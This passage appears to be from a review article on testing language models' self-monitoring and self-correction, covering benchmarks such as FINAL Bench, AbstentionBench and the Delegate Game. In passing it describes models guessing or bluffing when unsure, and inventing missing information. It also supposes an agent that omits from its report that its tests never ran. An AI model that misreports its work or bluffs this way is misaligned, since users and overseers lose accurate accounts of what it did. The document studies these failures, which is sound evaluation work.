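Reasoning models, which write a long trace before answering, recover much more often from planted errors. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning they recovered slightly more often when the error was in their own reply. Qwen3-235B, which can run with its thinking mode on or off, recovered from errors in its own reply 32.8% of the time with thinking off and 87.6% with it on. With thinking off and "Wait" added, it recovered 85.6% of the time.

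Tsui attributes the difference mainly to training data. In five datasets for training ordinary chat models, the typical example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". The typical example contained 30 such words in one dataset of reasoning traces and 170 in another.

To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces. On the GSM8K problems, the model's success rate after an error in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model had probably learned to reconsider its answers rather than to do arithmetic better. Its success rate with errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%.

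This is some of the best evidence that correction can improve separately from knowledge of the task. An ordinary accuracy benchmark could easily miss the improvement, since a model might reconsider more often while its knowledge of the task slightly declines. But the trained model may have reconsidered whether or not it had detected a problem, and the experiment cannot rule this out because it included no items that were right from the start.

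Training on reasoning traces does not always remove the blind spot. A version of the same 8B model that DeepSeek had trained on about 600,000 reasoning examples recovered from only 46.2% of trivial errors in its own reply, compared with 90.6% in the user's message. A 70B version had almost no gap on the mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues also describe research in which reasoning models reinforced their mistakes through flawed reflection.

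Tie and colleagues found that extra correction methods added little to DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model. They suggest, plausibly, that it already corrects itself while answering. But DeepSeek-V3 got 95.1% of GSM8K questions right at the first attempt, so correction could have added at most 4.9 percentage points on that benchmark. A small gain from a second review is weak evidence about whether the model corrected itself during the first attempt. A more informative test would insert errors at different points in the reasoning trace and record how often the model recovers, with unaltered traces for comparison.

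### Deciding when to attempt a repair

A model that regulates itself should review the answers most likely to be wrong and leave the rest. *CoT2-Meta* (2026) tests this on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The system explores several lines of reasoning for each problem and can try to repair any of them. One version tries to repair every line that survives an initial selection, another only those that show signs of trouble, and a third none.

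The selective version had the highest final accuracy. It also fixed the largest share of wrong lines of reasoning, spoiled the smallest share of right ones, and used fewer tokens than the version that repaired everything. These results are good evidence of regulation because a general tendency to change answers would normally fix more wrong reasoning but also spoil more right reasoning. The regulation belongs to the whole system, though, including the software that decides when to trigger a repair, so the results do not show that the language model would make the same choices unaided.

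When a model acts in the world, its actions can have consequences that a new answer will not undo. *UndoBench* (2026) measures recovery separately from task competence in AI agents that use software tools, and reports results by how reversible the actions are. In *VABench* (2026), a test of AI systems that control robot arms, annotators judge separately whether the system detected an error, corrected it during the attempt, and adjusted its behaviour after a failure.

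Scoring detection and correction separately distinguishes a robot that missed its mistake from one that noticed it but could not fix it. But VABench calculates these scores only from attempts with errors, so a robot could repeatedly interrupt successful movements without lowering its scores. The comparison between systems is also uneven, because a skilled system makes fewer errors, and the ones it does make may be harder to recover from.

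### FINAL Bench

FINAL Bench is a benchmark designed specifically to separate expressing doubt from correcting errors. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FINAL Bench*, describe 100 difficult tasks, each with a hidden trap such as a misleading statistic. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and scored each response on five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Quality of the reasoning process | 15% |
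| Metacognitive accuracy, including admitting uncertainty | 20% |
| Error recovery | 25% |
| Integration of different perspectives | 20% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 20% |

The models averaged 0.694 for metacognitive accuracy and 0.302 for error recovery. Kim and colleagues interpret the gap to mean that models can say "I might be wrong" but cannot fix their mistakes. However, these scores are average ratings on two different criteria, so they don't measure what share of their errors the models admitted or repaired.

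A model may also score low on recovery because it made no visible error to recover from. In one task in FINAL Bench, a patient takes three drugs, and the trap is to treat all three interactions between them as equally dangerous. According to the notes for that task, models that correct this overstatement score higher on error recovery. A model that judged the interactions correctly from the start would have nothing to correct.

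The initial responses came from a single request that did not ask for self-correction. When Kim and colleagues told the models to answer, criticise their answer and revise it, the average total score rose by 14.05 points out of 100, and 94.8% of the rise came from error recovery. The models wrote much more about finding and fixing errors, but final correctness contributed less than 1% of the gain, according to the FINAL Bench website. Correctness makes up 20% of the total, so the correctness score must have risen by less than one point out of 100.

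The judges, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were also among the nine models tested. Kim and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings on 20 tasks and report good agreement (a kappa of 0.87). This is evidence that the judges applied the rubric as people would, but it cannot show that the rubric measures successful correction. It is also unclear how many tasks the experiment used, because the website's headline figures refer to 100 tasks and some of its charts refer to 30.

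The benchmark's makers have a commercial interest in the conclusion that models cannot detect their own errors. VIDRAFT (2026), a Korean AI startup, introduced the benchmark with the company Ginigen AI. A later article, *Does Your LLM Know When It's About to Be Wrong?* (2026), promotes add-ons built with VIDRAFT's technology that predict when a model's answer is wrong. The add-ons are free to download, but they advertise VIDRAFT's platform.

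The article reports that one add-on raised AUROC by 0.800 over the model's own confidence. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the model's own score must have been 0.2 or lower, which would mean it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. More likely, the test included very few errors or the calculation was wrong.

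## Tests in which a model must act on its doubt

A model can rate its confidence in an answer at 30% and still give that answer to the user. Some tests therefore let the model decline a question, withdraw an answer, hand the question to a teammate or turn down a task, and record whether it does so in the right cases. Doing this well takes both monitoring and control, even if every question asks for a simple fact.

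### When answering pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding a scoring rule to ordinary benchmark questions. The evaluator chooses a threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

If p is the chance that an answer is right, the expected score for giving it is:

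p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering raises the expected score if p, the chance of being right, is above the threshold t, and lowers it if p is below t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. The model that gives its answer of 18 days an even chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point, so it should check for a leap year or say "I don't know".

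Ordinary accuracy is the same rule with t = 0, so a wrong answer loses no points and the expected score for answering is p. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

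A later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. It includes a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
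| GPT-5-mini, told to always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, so o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge.

The same figures give a rough test of GPT-5-mini's monitoring. When it could choose whether to answer, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When it was told to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only about 6. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on only about one in ten of the questions it had previously declined. Although SimpleQA tests only recall, the model's choices separated the facts it was likely to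 know from the ones it wasn't. It may have done this partly by recognising obscure topics, which an outside observer could do too.

### Telling models what an error costs

The *Nature* paper also tested whether models adjust when they know the scoring rule. It told four models that abstaining earned half a point and an error earned nothing. The incentives are the same as when abstaining earns nothing and an error loses a point. The table gives average scores per question on that second scale. In the last column, each model also compared two of its own answers and abstained if they were inconsistent.

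| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Every model scored higher when it was given the rule. Abstaining at random would have moved these positive scores towards zero, so the models must have abstained more often on questions they would have got wrong, or answered more carefully. But comparing two answers raised the scores further, so the models had not made full use of the available signs of error.

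The models also abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, though not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the comparison step, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored higher. With a penalty of 3, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. The negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right, so the models were overconfident.

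Even with a penalty for wrong answers, the score still reflects knowledge as well as self-regulation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 90 right scores 90 − 30 = 60 points. Another that gets 50 right and abstains on the 50 it doesn't know scores 50. The first model scores higher even though it never abstains. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing a model's right and wrong answers across several thresholds, which is more informative because the model's knowledge stays the same while the best policy for when to answer changes.

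*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* acknowledges that stating the rule has a drawback, since users rarely tell a model how sure it should be before it answers. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt states a penalty and still bluff in ordinary conversation.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models on 524 items in six areas. One task asks which of two numbers is larger, for example, and another asks what invented words mean. In five of the six areas, the model answers and then chooses whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet on it. The main measure is the withdraw delta:

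withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a delta of 30 percentage points. A model that keeps or withdraws every answer has a delta of 0.

Cacioli sorted the models into three profiles, which left six models that fitted none of them overall:

| Profile | Definition | Models |
|---|---|---|
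| Blanket confidence | Keeps at least 95% of answers | Four Gemini models and Qwen 80B Think |
| Blanket withdrawal | Keeps at most 10% of answers | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Selective sensitivity | Withdraw delta of at least 15 points | Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |

These profiles usefully describe behaviour, but their causes are harder to infer. Cacioli considers blanket confidence consistent with monitoring without control. It is equally consistent with no monitoring, since a model that keeps every answer gives no sign of having doubted any. The test also doesn't specify how bad a wrong answer would be. A model that is 60% sure should keep its answer if the threshold is 50% and withdraw it if the threshold is 75%, so two models with identical doubts but different thresholds could have different profiles. Cacioli acknowledges that the choice to keep or withdraw an answer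 may measure response style as well as monitoring.

DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly all its answers, although its reported accuracy was 100% in four of the five areas. Cacioli suggests that its long reasoning raises enough uncertainty to make it withdraw answers by default. But Qwen 80B Think also reasons at length and kept nearly all its answers, so long reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

The battery's most striking claim is that the rankings for accuracy and sensitivity are "largely inverted". These eight models illustrate it, with DeepSeek-R1 left out of both rankings:

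| Model | Accuracy rank | Sensitivity rank | Average withdraw delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 9 | +14.6 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | 18 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 19 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | +27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 1 | +39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 2 | +31.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 8 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 17 | +5.1 |

Accuracy and sensitivity look roughly unrelated across the models, so "inverted" is too strong a word for the rankings. Cacioli reports a correlation of 0.16, whereas inverted rankings would give one close to −1. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.6. Among the 12 models for which the paper prints both ranks, the rank correlation is about −0.19. The lack of a clear relationship is still a problem for anyone who treats a high accuracy score as evidence of good monitoring.

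Cacioli also cites the TriviaQA experiment as independent support for the inversion, but the pattern there did not survive Cacioli's correction of the marking.

Some of the largest deltas depend on very few errors. Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of 93.0 points on the number task, the highest in the paper's example of how much one model can vary. It got 97.7% of 88 items right, so it made only two errors. The figures fit exactly if it withdrew both wrong answers and six of its 86 right ones. Without this task, its average delta would fall from 39.4 to 26.0. GLM-5's delta of 59.1 on the social task would fit if it withdrew three of its five wrong answers and one of its 111 right ones.

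The battery is one independent researcher's work, and each model saw each item only once. Moving the cut-offs for the profiles by five points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models. But Cacioli registered the plans for five of the six tasks before collecting data, and published the items, data and code. The design is good for separating sensitivity from accuracy, but the rankings are provisional.

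In the sixth task, the model first chooses whether to answer directly, take a hint, or decline. A right answer earns full credit without a hint and half credit with one, and declining earns a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of these questions directly, so Cacioli concludes that it monitors its answers but does not regulate in advance.

However, answering directly was usually the right choice for Sonnet. Even if a hint guaranteed a right answer, it would raise the expected score only when the model's chance of answering correctly alone was below 50%. Sonnet's score of 0.910 is consistent with 65 right answers out of 71 direct attempts, plus one right answer with a hint. Asking for hints on the six questions it got wrong would have raised its score only to about 0.95. One sample question asks for the chemical formula of water, so a strong model had little use for hints. A test of regulation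 in advance needs more questions on which the model would benefit from help.

### Handing a question to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed an idea from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can choose to skip a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a record of a teammate's earlier answers, then either answers each question itself or leaves it to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible, so if the teammate is right 70% of the time, the model should answer only when its own chance of being right is above 70%. The teammate's accuracy plays the same role as t in the scoring rule.

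Ackerman used science questions from GPQA and factual questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The models had already answered the questions in a separate test, so Ackerman could check whether they delegated the ones they had got wrong. A model could also delegate any question that looks difficult, so the analysis controlled for features such as topic and length.

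Many models delegated somewhat selectively even after this correction, and newer ones generally did so more. But the effect was weak. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation between delegation and earlier correctness was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Correctness is an imperfect stand-in for doubt, because a model can be right by luck. For models whose option probabilities were available, Ackerman therefore also measured how evenly those probabilities were spread. This measure of uncertainty correlated with delegation at almost 0.5 for the best model.

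The games showed no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions. This is further evidence that recall questions can test metacognition, though it doesn't prove that they test it as well as reasoning questions do.

Visible cues often misled the models. Almost 30% of the question features that predicted more delegation also predicted better performance by the models. For example, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. Most OpenAI models were also biased towards answering questions themselves, in some cases even when the teammate's record was perfect.

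An effective player would make the team more accurate than either member alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. A model may fail because it misjudges its own chances, misjudges the teammate's, or judges both correctly and still refuses to delegate. The team's score alone does not distinguish these causes.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer and then avoid giving it. The model sees a question from the earlier test and a message that its previous answer was wrong, but it doesn't see that answer. If it had answered 18 to the date question, it would have to work out that it would say 18 and then choose something else. Models sometimes change answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a version that told them the answer had been lost in transmission, and measured how much more often they changed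 their answers when told they were wrong.

Many models did so, but the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman then checked whether the models were just choosing at random, picking implausible options or behaving more erratically. On both sets of multiple-choice questions, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed an effect that none of these explanations could account for. The models that did well here were often different from those that did well in the Delegate Game, so a model's ability to predict whether it will be right appears to be separate from its ability to predict what it will say.

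### Questions that have no good answer

A model may also need to abstain because of a problem with the question. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. They count a response as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer, for example by admitting ignorance or pointing out missing information. They group the questions into six kinds:

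| Kind of question | Example | What the model must notice |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Who was the first person to count the days of a year? | Nobody knows |
| False premise | Why did February have 31 days in 2024? | It had 29 |
| Out of date | Who is the mayor of this town now? | The answer may have changed since training |
| Subjective | Which month is the most beautiful? | It depends on taste |
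| Missing context | How much of a drug should a dog get at 5 mg per kg? | The question omits the dog's weight |
| Unclear intention | When does the bank open? | The user could mean many banks |

In this table, only the out-of-date question requires the model to know something about itself, namely when its training data end. The others mostly require knowledge of the world or careful reading. Someone can see that the dog's weight is missing without monitoring their own thinking. AbstentionBench therefore tests control over whether to answer, but a model can often tell that it should abstain by understanding the question.

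Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1. They mainly measured recall, which here means the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. A model could get perfect recall by never answering, but the researchers also checked for unnecessary abstentions and found few.

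Across Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on average abstention, even though larger models usually do better on standard benchmarks. Small differences between models should be interpreted with caution, because a language model classified whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length, s1.1 and a DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama, with the ordinary models they were built from. Surprisingly, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less in mathematics, where this training is supposed to help. In one test, the researchers deleted everything before the final question from GSM8K word problems. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

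Giving s1.1 a larger reasoning budget, up to 4,096 tokens, made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. An evaluator who measured only accuracy would have concluded that longer reasoning made the model more reliable. The models tested are now old, so the size of the decline may not apply to current ones, but the experiment clearly shows that accuracy can improve without better self-regulation.

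The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning traces but not in their final answers. If that uncertainty was genuine, they had detected a problem but failed to act on it or tell the user. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this explanation, reporting that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

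But a model can express doubt in its trace without having detected that the question is unanswerable. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted expressions of uncertainty in the traces as abstentions, they also counted more abstentions on answerable questions, particularly for s1.1, which its developers had trained to write "Wait" and criticise itself at length.

A system prompt that described when to abstain improved the results without causing many more unnecessary abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues think the models still have a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty. But a few sentences of instruction are unlikely to have given the models a new ability. They could probably already recognise some of the questions that called for abstention, and probably answered them because they had learned that users expect an answer.

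Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) introduced MetaMedQA in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* to test whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge, adjust their confidence and identify questions that lack necessary information. They found significant gaps in all three, even though language models reach expert-level accuracy on medical exams.

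The title's conclusion is broader than any single score can support. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reanalyses the benchmark's 1,373 items with two newer models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.5. It argues that a model may have some of these four abilities without the others: giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, recognising that the right option is missing, detecting that the answer is unknown, and abstaining. The distinction matters because recognising a missing option can depend on medical knowledge rather than doubt. A doctor who is sure of the diagnosis can see that it isn't on the list.

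### Agents that choose which tasks to attempt

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a command line, can waste hours or do damage if it takes on work it cannot finish. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models to predict whether they would succeed at each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models generally did no better, except among the Claude models.

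The researchers then gave the predictions consequences by offering a model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. The model could decline a contract and earn nothing, or accept it and earn $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. This is the scoring rule with t = 0.5, so a model should accept only if it is more likely to succeed than fail. After each accepted contract, they told the model whether it had succeeded.

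The choice of tasks removes much of the influence of skill. Barkan and colleagues arranged the contracts so that the model had a 50% chance of completing each one. Accepting all of them, or a random half, would therefore earn nothing on average. A model that accepts 50 of 100 contracts and completes 32 earns $32 − $18 = $14, which it can do only by picking tasks it can solve.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at distinguishing the tasks it could do from those it couldn't. It had been accepting too many tasks to make much use of its existing ability to distinguish them, and accepting fewer let it benefit from that ability. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or its acceptance rate after failures, and its profit stayed near zero.

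Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose sensibly given their estimates, but that the estimates were inaccurate. A model that expects to succeed 80% of the time should accept a contract, because it expects to earn 0.8 − 0.2 = $0.60. If its real chance is 50%, the decision is poor only because the estimate is wrong. That would be a failure of monitoring, whereas models seem to have failed at control as well on the unanswerable questions.

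However, the evidence for sensible control is weaker than it appears because the researchers estimated a separate attitude to risk for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell much more than its predicted success did, which they interpret as strong risk aversion. The model may instead have learned something from the failures that affected its decisions but not its stated percentages. If so, its decisions reflected its doubts better than its confidence ratings did.

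Overconfidence persists in some newer agents. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before taking any action. The table shows how far the average prediction exceeded the actual success rate on two benchmarks, the second of which is harder:

| Model | TBLITE | TB2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
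| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

All the models lowered their predictions for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. A developer who used these predictions to pass difficult tasks to a stronger model would pass on too few, especially from the smaller models. These averages don't show whether the models gave lower predictions for the tasks they went on to fail. If they did, the developer could raise the confidence required before an agent starts work.

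Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents correct their estimates of their chance of success after seeing the code and trying a few things. They used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that each take many steps, allowed 70 tool calls per problem, and asked for a new estimate after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only one of the ten models, GPT-4o, became substantially less overconfident. Only four models were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures at the end than at the start, and the reasoning models had no advantage.

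One possible explanation is that an agent mistakes its own progress for evidence of success. After 40 tool calls, the record contains many completed steps, but most of them would also be there if the agent had misunderstood the problem. The experiment does not test control, because the agent could not stop early to save effort. Adding that option, with a penalty for each call, would show whether an agent abandons attempts it is likely to fail.

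The repeated questions also revealed the agent's assessment in a way that ordinary use does not. If an agent delivers a program without mentioning that its tests never ran, it may have missed the error message, which is a failure of monitoring, or it may have noticed the problem and left it out of its report. The final message is the same either way, but the log may show which happened. For example, an agent that tried three times to restart the tests had noticed that they were not running.

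## Choosing tasks that require monitoring and correction

An evaluator who wants to test self-regulation has to choose a protocol as well as questions. Under the right protocol, even simple factual questions can test whether a model detects its own uncertainty and acts on it. Harder questions, such as olympiad problems, don't make up for the wrong protocol, because they still test only mathematics.

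### Six steps

1. Name the ability. It may be monitoring, control, or one part of correction, such as locating a faulty step. Each needs a different response from the model. A confidence rating is enough to test monitoring, but a test of control has to offer the model a choice.
2. Choose questions on which the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Nobody can measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones without plenty of both. With 200 questions and a true AUROC of 0.75, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.07 if half the answers are right, but at least ±0.13 if 95% are.
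3. Make the result depend on the model's self-assessment, for example by deducting points for wrong answers, and tell the model the rule. Otherwise it has no reason to act on its doubts, and a failure to act is weak evidence that it had none.
4. Withhold feedback that reveals the error. A model that hears that its answer is wrong no longer has to notice.
5. Score regulation separately from accuracy. Report how many wrong answers the model withdrew or repaired and how many right ones it withdrew or spoiled, alongside its initial accuracy. A single total can rise just because the model learned more about the subject.
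6. Check for memorised questions by changing the details or writing new questions of the same kind. A model that remembers the answer has nothing to correct.

To choose the questions, the evaluator should first do a trial run in which the model attempts each candidate question several times in separate conversations. The evaluator should then discard those answers and score new ones. A model may fail a question once through bad luck, and an ordinary second attempt would often look like a correction. Answers also change with the setting. Ackerman found that when models in the Delegate Game chose to answer a question themselves, almost 30% of their answers differed from the ones they had given in the earlier test.

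It is tempting to keep only questions on which the model's answer varies, but a good set also includes some that it gets wrong every time. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They compared the predictions with the models' actual accuracy and with their consistency, which they defined as

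consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how widely they are spread. A model that always picks the same option has a consistency of 1, even if the option is wrong.

On questions unlike the training data, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For one model tested on medical topics outside its training set, they correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model gave high ratings to many questions on which it consistently chose a wrong option. If an evaluator leaves out such questions, consistency and accuracy nearly coincide, and the results no longer show this weakness.

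If a test withholds feedback, its prompts also shouldn't hint at whether the first answer was right. In one prompt, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model to write "a new, correct solution" using a critique of its previous attempt. This wording suggests that the previous attempt was wrong, although the prompt also tells the model to keep its original logic if the critique found no errors. It would be safer to tell the model that its answer may be right or wrong and ask for a final answer.

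### Ruling out other explanations

A model can do well on such a test without regulating itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) found only small and inconsistent signs that models can control their internal representations, and it urges researchers to separate genuine metacognition from results that superficial strategies can explain. Researchers can rule out the most likely alternative explanations with five comparisons, known as experimental controls (a different sense of "control" from metacognitive control).

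| Comparison | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | The final score is high only because the first answers were good |
| Always change or withdraw the answer | A general readiness to change or withdraw answers is enough |
| Make a second attempt with equal computation but no reflection | The gain comes from extra attempts or extra text |
| Have an outside predictor judge from the question alone | The model only recognises questions that look hard |
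| Include correct answers that the model should leave alone | The model changes answers because someone asked for a review |

Always changing the answer can improve a model's score. If a model gets 40% of a set of yes/no questions right, reversing every answer raises its score to 60%.

The equal-computation comparison matters because reviewing an answer takes extra model calls. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, one round of review took three calls: one to answer, one to criticise and one to revise. GPT-3.5 got 76.7% of GSM8K problems right with a single answer and 82.5% when the researchers took the most common of three independent answers. A review that raised the score to 81% would look like successful correction, even though voting scores higher with the same number of calls.

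*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared having small models reflect on a failed program with having them try again without seeing it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 6.1 points lower with reflection. Models that saw their earlier program often wrote nearly the same one again. A 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way, but reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens. An evaluator should therefore match the number of tokens as well as the number of attempts.

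The evaluator should also give the model the same tools in every condition. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* points out that letting a model look up information can make its refusals more appropriate without improving its ability to assess its own knowledge.

A simple outside predictor can estimate a model's accuracy better than the model itself can. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked models that interpret images to predict their accuracy on various visual skills. Given a record of 15 earlier questions per skill, with their answers and whether each was correct, the models made predictions that were off by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Using the accuracy in the record as the prediction gave an error of 8.7 points, and adjusting it towards other models' average accuracy reduced the error to 5.8.

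Ackerman had some of the models estimate what percentage of college-educated people would know each answer. These estimates, combined with visible features such as the topic, often predicted a model's decisions to delegate at least as well as whether it had answered the question correctly earlier. The models may therefore have been judging how hard a question would be for people in general.

Researchers can also adjust for visible difficulty statistically. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that one model's confidence was 5.15 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones after adjustment for evidence strength, information quality and prompt format. The adjusted difference is better evidence of self-assessment than the raw one, although cues left out of the adjustment, such as a disease's rarity, could still explain it.

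A model needs to beat the outside predictor only to support a claim that it has self-knowledge. Its warnings can be useful to a user even if it doesn't.

### A recall question that tests control

A model that answers 1750 when asked what year the astronomer Caroline Herschel was born has shown only that it knows the date. But the question can be part of a good test if the evaluator combines it with questions about other scientists, ranging from famous to obscure.

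Suppose an evaluator wants to test control, specifically whether a model withdraws birth years that are likely to be wrong. After a trial run, the evaluator picks 200 scientists, expecting the model to get about 120 of their birth years right. For each scientist, the model gives a year and then keeps or withdraws it. A kept answer earns 1 point if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, while a withdrawn answer earns 0, so the model should keep an answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The evaluator tells the model these rules but gives it no feedback on its answers.

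The model might give the right year for 120 questions and the wrong year for 80, then withdraw 56 of the wrong answers and 18 of the right ones. For comparison, a second model would see only the questions and pick the 74 it considers hardest.

| Policy | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices | 102 | 24 | 30 |
| Keep everything | 120 | 80 | −120 |
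| Withdraw everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withdraw the 74 that look hardest | 90 | 36 | −18 |

An ordinary benchmark would record only the 120 right answers. This task also records that the model withdrew 70% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones, a difference of 55 points. For the outside predictor, the figures were 55% and 25%, a difference of 30 points. So recognising obscure names explains only part of the model's success.

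For the equal-computation comparison, the evaluator could ask each question again in a new conversation and withdraw the answer if the two years differ. If this worked as well as letting the model choose which answers to withdraw, the model's judgement would add nothing beyond what repetition provides. A separate run that asks for confidence ratings would help to explain a poor result. If the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones but the withdrawals did not, the model would be failing at control rather than monitoring.

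A recall test is supposed to draw on remembered birth years, but the model may also have learned how to respond to these particular questions, for example from published results listing the names that earlier models got wrong. The evaluator can check for this by repeating the test with new scientists whose birth years are about as hard to recall.

### An arithmetic problem that tests only arithmetic

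In a GSM8K problem that Tie and colleagues give as an example, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The solver must find his profit. The increase is 150% of $80,000, or $120,000, so the house is worth $200,000 and the profit is $70,000. A careless solver might take $120,000 as the new value and report a loss of $10,000.

This problem seems to test self-regulation better than a question about a birth year, because it takes several steps and a solver could catch the mistake by noticing that an increase of 150% must more than double the value. But if the evaluator records only the final answer, "$70,000" could come from a model that caught this mistake, one that never made it, or one that remembered the solution. Strong models also rarely get such problems wrong, so there would be few errors to catch.

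Training a model to reflect does not solve this problem. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that training on solutions with more reflection mainly made models' first answers more accurate and did little to help them correct wrong ones. A follow-up experiment with about 6,000 problems varied the share of training solutions in which reflection had fixed a wrong answer, from none to all, and the resulting models had similar accuracy. A higher arithmetic score after such training is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at correcting its mistakes.

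Adding a review step to a task does not ensure that the task requires monitoring and correction. In Tie and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy on GSM8K was 92.0% with step-by-step reasoning and no review, and 92.2% with chain-of-verification.

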